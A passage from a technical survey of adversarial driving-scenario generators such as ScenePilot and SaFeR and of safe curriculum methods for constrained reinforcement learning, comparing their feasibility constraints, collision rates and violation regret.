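Chen and colleagues also trained new driving policies in each kind of traffic. When they tested these policies in FREA's traffic in Town05, the policy trained in FREA's traffic collided in 31% of runs, compared with 36% for the one trained in PPO's traffic and 39% for the one trained in ordinary traffic. In ordinary Town05 traffic, the figures were 3%, 17% and 11%, respectively. In ordinary Town02 traffic, however, all three policies collided in about 40% of runs.

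### Physical limits as the constraint

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, derive the constraint from braking and steering limits instead of driving data. Their generator solves this problem:

maximize J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε

Here φ is the estimated risk that the tested car will crash. A small network learns this estimate during the attacks. The score σ measures whether the car could still physically avoid a collision. J_φ and J_σ are the discounted sums of φ and σ over an episode, and ε is a safety margin.

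ScenePilot computes σ by comparing the gap between the car and the attacker with the distance they would need if both braked as hard as possible with no reaction delay. For two vehicles driving towards each other, this is the sum of their stopping distances. The car may also swerve, so the score can include the sideways distance it could cover before impact, ½at², where a is the highest sideways acceleration relative to the attacker and t is the time to collision. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and one second left, that is 1 metre. A score below 0 is meant to show that no combination of braking and steering could prevent the crash.

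A limit on the discounted sum J_σ would let easy moments offset those when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, with σ at 0.5 for the first 95 and −1 for the last five, when the crash has become unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 95 steps add about 30.8 to J_σ and the last five subtract 1.9, leaving 28.9, far above 0.35, the highest ε that ScenePilot uses. The plain average, 0.425, would also pass. Discounting makes the problem worse because crashes come at the end of an episode, where steps have the least weight. A multiplier on J_σ would not help, since it would fall to zero while the sum stayed above the limit.

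Ruan and colleagues therefore apply ε to individual steps during training. If σ is below ε at the current or next step, the update trains the generator only to restore feasibility. Otherwise, it trains the generator only to increase risk. They call this step-level shielding, although in safe reinforcement learning a shield often means something that blocks unsafe actions. Like FREA's switch, ScenePilot's shield changes only what the generator learns from each step, so either generator can still create an infeasible situation after training.

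The margin ε moves through eight levels between 0 and 0.35, changing every 100 episodes, so that the generator explores situations at different distances from the physical limit. Ruan and colleagues report how often the tested car crashed at each level in some of their scenarios:

| Margin ε | Collision rate during training |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
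| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

A wide margin therefore removes the failures that the generator is supposed to find.

### ScenePilot's results

The main tests used eight traffic situations from SafeBench, a benchmark built on CARLA. For each route, Ruan and colleagues trained ScenePilot for 3,000 episodes, kept the ten most dangerous, and replayed them with three learned driving controllers. The controllers crashed in 89.3% of the replays, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best competing generator. But in the situation where vehicles negotiate a crossing, ChatScene caused crashes in 86% of replays and ScenePilot in 79%.

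The higher collision rate did not come from more impossible situations, at least by ScenePilot's own score, σ. Ruan and colleagues measured how often σ fell below 0 before a crash, excluding the last 0.8 seconds, when they treat the crash as unavoidable. This happened much less often with ScenePilot than with ChatScene, though the paper shows the comparison only in a graph.

The three controllers were easy targets because each received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle was in front. Ruan and colleagues also tested 100 left-turn scenarios on a wider range of driving systems. Collision rates ran from 11% for CARLA's autopilot to 88% for one of the learned controllers. They averaged 49%, compared with 38% for scenarios from KING, an older generator.

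In an ablation, the experimenters removed parts of ScenePilot and tested it on red-light and right-turn scenarios. The full method, which limits both physical feasibility and the car's estimated risk, caused crashes in 93% of red-light scenarios and 91% of right turns. The rates were 75% and 74% with only the feasibility limit, and 37% and 12% with only the risk limit. The full method also covered more than twice as many combinations of risk and feasibility as the version with only the feasibility limit.

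The ablation does not show how much the step-level rule contributes, because no version replaced it with a limit on J_σ. FREA's comparison with FPPO-RS comes closer to testing this, because FPPO-RS adds a penalty to the reward, which, like a limit on J_σ, lets gains at some steps offset infeasibility at others.

Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of the controllers on ScenePilot's scenarios and tested it on routes it had not seen, using scenes from several generators. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenarios reduced it to 13.4%. After ScenePilot training, the controller crashed in 12.5% of lane-change scenes, compared with 55% after ChatScene training, but it crashed more often in scenes with obstacles on a straight road, at 20% compared with 5%.

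Caution may explain some of the drop. Long fine-tuning can teach a car to stop, so Ruan and colleagues considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route, then selected the one with the fewest collisions. A car could still stop after passing that threshold. But the benchmark's overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so stopping is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

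### Checking each move before the attacker makes it

SaFeR applies a feasibility test while the generator is running. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, began with a model of recorded traffic that predicts a vehicle's next move from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. At each decision, SaFeR takes the attacker's 20 most likely moves and assigns each one a loss:

- If the tested car could still escape after the move, the loss is the distance between the two vehicles.
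- If the car could not escape, the loss is V plus 50.

SaFeR then chooses the move with the lowest loss, which brings the attacker as close as possible while leaving the car an escape. The constant of 50 ranks infeasible moves behind feasible ones, so SaFeR should choose an infeasible move only when all 20 are infeasible. The values of V come from a network that Cui and colleagues trained in much the same way as FREA's, on 300,000 interactions involving two driving systems.

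The tests had two stages. In the first, the car repeated its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate showed whether the attack would have hit it. In the second, a planner drove the car and could react, and the solution rate showed how often it avoided a collision. The results on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's driving data were:

| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
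| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility test | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| ADV-BMT, with no feasibility test | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The feasibility test reduced SaFeR's collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and raised its solution rate by 33.8 points. The solution rate has to be read alongside the collision rate, because harmless scenarios are easy to solve. When SaFeR considered only 10 moves at a time, for example, its solution rate was 90.1% but its collision rate was only 20.3%. If the two rates cover the same scenarios, at least 62.6% of SaFeR's attacks hit the unresponsive car but left the planner a way to avoid the collision. Without the feasibility test, that minimum is 35.4%.

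The planner's success is better evidence of feasibility than V alone because it shows an actual escape. But the planner also supplied some of the data for V, so the two checks are not fully independent.

### What should count as solvable

Ruan and colleagues object that FREA's feasible region depends on the driving system. A state that existing systems cannot escape may still be physically solvable. A generator that avoids such states will miss the failures that reveal most about what those systems lack.

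FREA's region does not depend on one driver by definition, because V takes the minimum over all policies. But the objection does apply to the estimate of V, which is learned from recorded drivers. If none of them tried an emergency swerve, the data contain little evidence that one would work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to the limited amount of data.

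Those settings affect how far ahead the network can recognize an unavoidable crash. FREA's update rule discounts the future, so for a certain collision k steps away it gives

V = 19 × 0.98ᵏ − 1

This falls below zero beyond 145 steps, and the state then counts as feasible. Chen and colleagues also tried setting h to 12 instead of 18 on contact, which lowers the limit to 126 steps. They chose these values so that V would average close to zero during training, which has no direct connection to what a car can do.

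A physical test does not depend on recorded drivers and applies the same standard to every system. But ScenePilot's score assumes that the driver reacts instantly, and it accounts for only the car and its attacker. A third vehicle or a kerb could block the swerve that the score counts as an escape. A region learned from traffic data can in principle account for other vehicles, because h registers contact with any of them.

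The physical test also depends on chosen numbers. ScenePilot assumes that the tested car can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s². *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses 6.5 m/s², which it describes as a heuristic, in a simpler test of whether a collision was avoidable. At 10 m/s, a car needs 16.7 metres to stop under the first assumption and 7.7 metres under the second. If an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead, the car can therefore stop in time only under the second assumption.

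*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reaction delay. The generator first plans an attack on a car that does not react. The car must then keep its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, a delay in which it travels 6 metres at 10 m/s. The scenario is avoidable if some path from that point stays on the road and avoids every collision except one from behind.

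The program that finds this path uses the attacker's future actions, which a driver would not know. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested a simple response that doesn't need this information, in which the car waits out the delay and then brakes in its lane. This response avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that had passed their other checks, and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s².

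A demonstrated response of this kind is the best reason to admit a level for training, because the student could realistically learn it. A physical limit that assumes strong brakes is more useful for rejecting levels, because it excludes only those on which even an ideal driver would crash. The remaining levels are in dispute because they are physically solvable but no tested driver has solved them.

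### Solvable failures and regret

ScenePilot searches for scenarios that are solvable in principle but that the tested car fails. If safety is the only goal, as in the avoidance tasks of So and colleagues, these are the scenarios with a regret of 1, so an exact regret-maximizing generator would also choose them.

The constraint matches regret less closely when it applies to every step. Suppose a car approaches a junction too fast and crashes, but braking earlier would have prevented it. The scenario has a regret of 1 because a safe policy existed at the start. But in the last moments before impact, no policy can prevent the crash, so those states violate the constraint and the generator learns to avoid them. As Chen and colleagues note, every run that ends in a collision must pass through infeasible states. A step-level constraint therefore discourages some of the failures that a regret-maximizing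 generator would search for. A test of the whole level, like the one in Feasibility-Guided Exploration, would accept this scenario.

This may help explain why FREA caused so few crashes. Its collision rate was about 5%, so its scenarios have an average regret of at most 0.05 on the same scale. They are useful for studying near misses but leave little for a skilled driver to correct.

Hidden information is another source of mismatch. ScenePilot's score uses the exact positions and speeds of both vehicles, while its learned controllers only know whether a vehicle is in front. A controller may therefore crash into a car approaching from the side that it could not detect. Its regret is high relative to a comparator that knows the scenario, but some of that regret may be irreducible. Fine-tuning removed most crashes with the same four inputs, so many were avoidable even without seeing the attacker,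 perhaps by driving more cautiously.

Driving rewards also usually include progress, which affects regret but not ScenePilot's risk estimate. If a car can stay safe only by stopping short of its destination, ScenePilot's generator gains little from that scenario once the car has learned to stop. The scenario can still have high regret, as level B does.

Some driving curricula use regret but do not constrain the generator. *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* (2024) combines a scenario generator with replay and estimates regret from the best return so far. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) applied replay to as many as 80,000 recorded traffic scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, their curriculum reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than domain randomization.

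Their comparison of scores shows that a crash can be mistaken for regret. PLR's original score, the average size of the student's prediction errors, treats an unexpected penalty the same as an unexpected reward. Crashes therefore raised the score, which correlated with the rates of collisions and off-road driving. A high score may mean only that a crash surprised the student, whether or not another policy could have avoided it. The score based on the student's best return so far did not have this problem and was the most reliable of the regret estimates. The experiments penalized collisions in the reward but had no cost budget or feasibility test.

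## Limiting violations during training by choosing the order of levels

The driving generators limit how dangerous a situation may become, but not how often the student crashes while it learns. Other methods try to limit such failures by starting with levels where the student does little harm and moving to riskier ones as it becomes safer.

### Counting violations over a whole training run

These methods aim for low constraint-violation regret, which is the total cost above budget during training:

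constraint-violation regret = sum over episodes of max(0, C(π) − d)

Here π is the student's policy in each episode. Suppose the expected costs of three successive episodes are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the budget is 1. Only the first episode exceeds the budget, by 2, so the total violation is 2. The 0.5 left unused in the third episode is not subtracted. If it were, the total would be 1.5, and three more episodes with a cost of 0.5 would bring it to zero. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this offsetting error cancellation. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) points out that a bound on the total without cancellation also bounds the total with cancellation, but not the reverse.

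When a generator chooses the levels, C(π) is an average over the levels it currently draws from, so with a budget above 0, harmless levels can offset violations on dangerous ones. Under any budget, a generator can keep violation regret at zero by never showing the student a hazard. Violation regret is therefore informative only alongside the student's results on the levels the student is meant to master.

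Final results alone can be just as misleading. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots with cost budgets, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget. On a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, all four constrained methods tested finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the whole budget on average.

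### Whether violations in a simulator matter

Violation regret matters most when training involves real equipment or people. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that a self-driving system needs much of its training on a physical car, where mistakes can damage property and hurt people.

A crash in a simulator harms no one. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes methods that train inside a learned simulator as completely safe during training, whereas a method that trains directly in the task environment takes about 50,000 unsafe steps. *SPoRt* (2025) disregards violations made while training its starting policy, because only the finished policy affects its results. On this view, a designer needs to check only the finished policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer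 with Lifetime Validity* (2026) offers such a check. A safe policy already in operation collects data, and a statistical test on that data determines whether a policy trained in simulation may replace it.

The objection is strong here because a generator that moves walls and hazards usually needs a simulator. All the level-ordering experiments described below took place in simulation. Even *SafeExplorer* (2026), which aims to prevent hardware damage during training, has so far reduced falls only in simulation.

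The order of levels can also affect the final policy. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on the video game Doom, compared two ways of training a constrained student for 300 million steps. One used only the hardest setting, and the other used three settings of increasing difficulty for 100 million steps each. In one task, the gradual approach raised the final reward from 6.65 to 18.82 but also raised the cost from 3.89 to 4.90. In another, it raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 at almost the same cost. *HASARD* used these two tasks because the student's results differed greatly between settings, which suggested that easier practice would help.

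Tomilin and colleagues found more mixed results. Starting with easier settings improved the final policies when a two-legged robot had to step around hazards and when a humanoid had to crouch under a height limit. It helped all but one method on a robot-arm task and none on a navigation task. Both benchmarks had costs, budgets and a fixed order of difficulty, but no generator. Their results show that ordering can improve a constrained student's final policy, but not that fewer violations during training lead to a safer policy afterwards.

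### How Safe Curriculum Generation chooses levels

Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which Koprulu and colleagues published in 2025, orders levels automatically. It works in a contextual constrained MDP, a family of constrained MDPs with one for each level θ. The level can change the dynamics, reward, cost and starting state, and the student can see θ. The designer supplies a target distribution, which specifies the levels the student must eventually handle and how often each occurs. The student tries to maximize average return on those levels while keeping average cost within the budget.

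SCG builds on an earlier method, CURROT, which moves the training levels step by step towards the target. CURROT measures the remaining gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the levels in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If every training level has its goal 2 metres short of the matching target goal, the distance is 2.

CURROT considers only reward. In one test maze, the student starts in the bottom left corner and the target goals lie along the top, with a hazardous area in between. As the student improves, CURROT moves the goals straight through the hazard. The student must then either enter the hazard or give up the goal, as on level B.

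SCG adds a condition on cost. At each update, it looks for a new distribution of levels, q, that solves this problem:

minimize distance(q, target)

subject to

- R(π, θ) ≥ ζ for every level θ in q
- C(π, θ) ≤ κ for every level θ in q
- distance(q, q₊) ≤ δ

The threshold ζ applies to return and κ applies to cost. Each level must meet both conditions on its own, so a dangerous level cannot be offset by a harmless one, or a high cost by a high return. The last condition keeps the new levels close to q₊, a distribution built from levels where the student recently did well. SCG estimates return and cost from stored episodes, so it can still admit a dangerous level by mistake.

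Early in training, the student may do well on very few levels. SCG therefore builds q₊ in three phases:

1. **Safety.** SCG stores levels on which the student's cost is no higher than the median of those already stored. It then searches near them, at first giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost. This phase ends when the median cost falls to κ.
2. **Performance.** SCG does the same for levels with high returns, until the median return reaches ζ.
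3. **Approach to the target.** A level now counts as a success only if it meets both thresholds. SCG replaces the stored levels with successful ones that are closer to the target.

In some tasks, SCG also shifts the weight gradually between cost and return during the first two phases.

### Results in the maze, goal and push tasks

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the maze and in two simulated robot tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other, the student had to push a box to a goal and could get trapped in a dead end. Each level specified the goal's position and how close the student had to get to it. The researchers trained each method ten times in the maze and five times in each robot task, and used the same Lagrangian algorithm for the student throughout.

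The student's budget was 0, but κ was 0.25 in the maze and 1 in the robot tasks, so the generator could choose levels on which the student was expected to exceed the budget a little.

The comparison included CURROT, PLR and three other curriculum methods, as well as training directly on the target levels. It also included two simple ways to make CURROT safer. One subtracted cost from reward and required R − C to be at least ζ. The other replaced the condition on return with one on cost. The main results were:

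| Method | Final policy on the target levels | Violation regret during training |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | zero cost and the highest median success in all three tasks | lowest among methods that matched its final results |
| CURROT | zero cost in all three, but full success only in the maze | high in the maze |
| Cost subtracted from reward | high median success in the maze, but some runs failed; weaker or unreliable elsewhere | similar to SCG or lower in the maze, similar in the goal task |
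| Condition on cost only | success varied between runs | similar to SCG or lower in the maze, similar in the goal task |
| Target levels only | unreliable | lowest in the maze, among the highest elsewhere |
| PLR | behind on both cost and success | rose very quickly in the maze |

In the maze, training directly on the target levels, rather than with SCG, led to the lowest violation regret, probably because the student trained this way became too cautious to reach the goals.

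Subtracting cost from reward lets a high return offset a high cost, which SCG's separate conditions prevent. With ζ at 0.6, a level with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3 passes the combined test, as does one with a return of 0.6 and no cost. In the maze, SCG would reject the first level because its cost is above the 0.25 limit.

The PLR runs are unusually relevant because they combined a replay generator, a student with a budget and a separate count of violations. The generator had no cost limit, and its student did worse than SCG's on both safety and success, as one would expect if a generator that ignores cost works against the student's constraint. But the runs were a weak test of regret-based generators because they used PLR's original score, which is only loosely related to regret. Koprulu and colleagues also describe PLR as unsuited to these tasks because it assumes a list of separate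 levels, whereas the goals here could lie anywhere in a continuous space.

Changing the student's algorithm did not achieve the same result as changing the order of levels. In the push task, three other constrained methods were trained directly on the target levels, and all had high violation regret and failed to learn the best behaviour in several runs.

The constraint covers only the student's average cost over the target levels, so Koprulu and colleagues also checked the final policies on individual levels. Students trained with SCG reached the goal at zero cost on all of these levels except a few in the goal task whose goals lay just beyond the hazards.

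### What each phase contributes

In the push task, Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG without its safety phase, without its performance phase, and without both. Skipping both phases gave the highest violation regret and the slowest learning. Skipping only the safety phase raised violation regret slightly, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. When only the performance phase was skipped, violation regret stayed low and the student learned a little more slowly.

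A stricter limit on the generator did not always produce a safer student. When the experimenters lowered κ from 1 to 0.5, some runs had fewer violations during training, but results varied more and several final policies still incurred costs on the target levels. This may be because the generator held back levels the student needed to practise on.

SCG gives no guarantee on total violations. If the initial levels are unsafe, it may need several updates to find safe ones. It also moves towards the designer's target levels instead of maximizing regret.

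### A teacher that resets the student

Turchetta and colleagues had already used a curriculum in 2020 to prevent violations, but their teacher chose ways to rescue the student instead of choosing levels. Each rescue method has a set of trigger states, and when the student enters one, the teacher moves the student to a safe state.

They prove that these rescues prevent all violations during training if the student cannot reach an unsafe state without first passing through a trigger state. They also prove that the student stays within the original task's failure limit once the teacher is gone, provided that the rescues and failures the teacher allows add up to no more than that limit. For example, suppose the original task allows 0.1 failures per episode on average, and the teacher allows 0.08 rescues and 0.02 failures. Even if every rescue would have become a failure without the teacher, the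 total stays within 0.1.

The teacher learns when to switch between rescue methods by training a series of students and adjusting its rules after each one. In the Frozen Lake grid world, it learned to return students to their previous position at first and to send them back to the start later. Using only the first method let students recover from mistakes in ways the real task would not allow, while using only the second kept them from exploring far enough to find the goal.

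The teacher was also effective in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground it cannot sense:

| Teacher | Failures during training | Success rate afterwards | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow safety zone only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide safety zone only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Learned switch from narrow to wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

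The learned teacher nearly eliminated training failures with little loss in final performance. Students trained with the narrow zone failed least during training but most afterwards, because they had seen too little of the environment. Reducing violations during training can therefore make the final policy less safe.

The method also needs reliable rescue controllers. *ENPIRE* (2026) uses a simple version on real robots that ends the attempt and triggers an automatic reset when a safety limit is crossed. But frequent interventions can disrupt learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that training gradually became unstable when a safe controller kept taking over, and attributes this to sudden changes in the data. Turchetta's experiments had a constrained student and an adaptive teacher, but no regret objective or level generator.

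### Waiting until the student is safe enough

*Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) uses a simpler approach, a fixed series of seven hand-designed levels. Each level is slightly harder than the last and more like the target. The student moves on after enough training periods in which it completes the task and its expected cost stays below a chosen multiple of the budget. A multiple above 1 lets it advance sooner, while one below 1 requires it to be safer first.

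They compared this adaptive schedule with a fixed schedule and with training on the target alone, using a Lagrangian student and a budget of 5. The adaptive schedule had the lowest violation regret on each of the three hardest target levels, mainly because it avoided much of the surge in cost at the start of training. Its return was slightly lower than that of training on the target alone, but the two were closer in how often students reached the goal within budget.

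The schedule can also hold a student back indefinitely. Many students trained with two other constrained algorithms never reached the target level, so low violation regret in those runs could have come from staying on easier levels. A designer could limit the time spent on each level, but that would move some students on before they were ready. These experiments had an adaptive order and a constrained student, but no level generator. Toonen and Simão acknowledge that it is unclear how to automate level design while keeping the student safe.

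### Targeting states that may be unsafe

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) reverses the usual order. The student first trains normally for 100,000 episodes. The method then uses sampled runs to draw a strict and a lenient boundary around the states it classifies as safe. States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The student trains for another 100,000 episodes from starting positions likely to lead to these states.

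The method's lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation come from 1,000 sampled runs. "Probably approximately safe" means that these bounds hold with a chosen level of confidence, so they do not rule out violations. The bounds changed as follows:

| Task | After ordinary training | After targeted training | After more ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
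| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The reduced upper bounds matter more for safety than the narrower ranges, because a policy with a range of 49% to 51% would still be dangerous. In both tasks, targeted training also gave a higher average reward than further ordinary training.

These results support practising near the limits of safe behaviour, but they do not show that the method makes training safe, because Prashant and Easwaran measured the violation probability of the trained policies rather than constraint-violation regret. Their generator had safety constraints to test against but did not maximize regret, and the student trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

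### Low-cost levels and high-regret levels

SCG favours levels where the student already behaves safely, while a regret-maximizing generator selects levels where the student performs furthest below the optimum. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that regret tends to favour the simplest unsolved levels, so the two methods can still start with similar levels.

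Suppose SCG requires a return of at least 5 and a cost of 0. Of the example levels, only A qualifies for the cautious student, with a return of 8. A generator that ignores cost would choose B or C instead.

The reckless student violates the limit on all three levels, so none qualifies. SCG's safety phase would favour A and B, where the student's cost is 1, over C, where it is 2. A regret-maximizing generator that weighted cost heavily enough would start with A. Once the student had learned the detour, that generator would drop A, while SCG would keep it and look for similar levels closer to the target.

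Keeping violation regret low therefore conflicts with finding the student's worst mistakes. Testing the student on a level where it is unsafe adds to the total. A generator that never finds such levels keeps the total low but leaves the student unprepared for them, which matters most when the hazards are rare.

### Running one phase after the other

A designer could use SCG until the student handles ordinary levels safely, then switch to a regret-maximizing generator to find the remaining failures. Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that tested this sequence.

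Some driving curricula come close. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gradually makes attacks on the student's car more severe and more frequent, so the car learns to handle common disturbances first. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) selects solvable attacks based on the driver's predicted ability. Training on solvable attacks gave better results than training on unrestricted ones, and selecting them by predicted ability further increased route completion, to 79% in normal traffic and 72% under attack. Neither paper shows what would happen after a switch to regret.

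Teaching safety first would reduce later violations only if the student could apply what it had learned to more dangerous levels. Tomilin and colleagues tested the opposite order, training students for reward alone before adding a constraint. On the robot-arm task, all but one method still exceeded the budget after the constraint was added. But the same order helped on the task of stepping around hazards, because students trained with a constraint from the start had become too cautious. These tests suggest that early habits can persist but do not establish that one order is always better.

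The switch could also undo what the student had learned, unless the new generator had a feasibility filter to remove C and a measure of regret that did not count staying safe on B as a failure.

If SCG had kept costs low, the multiplier λ might be close to zero when the dangerous levels began, and the student could then violate the limit many times while λ rose. A designer could start the second phase with a higher λ or keep some easier levels in it, but no experiment has tested whether either change would prevent these violations.

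If the student will eventually train on a real machine, the reverse order may make more sense. A regret-maximizing generator could first expose the student's mistakes in simulation, where crashes are harmless, and the designer could then order the physical tasks from low to high risk. This would keep the search for dangerous levels away from real equipment, but this approach is also untested.
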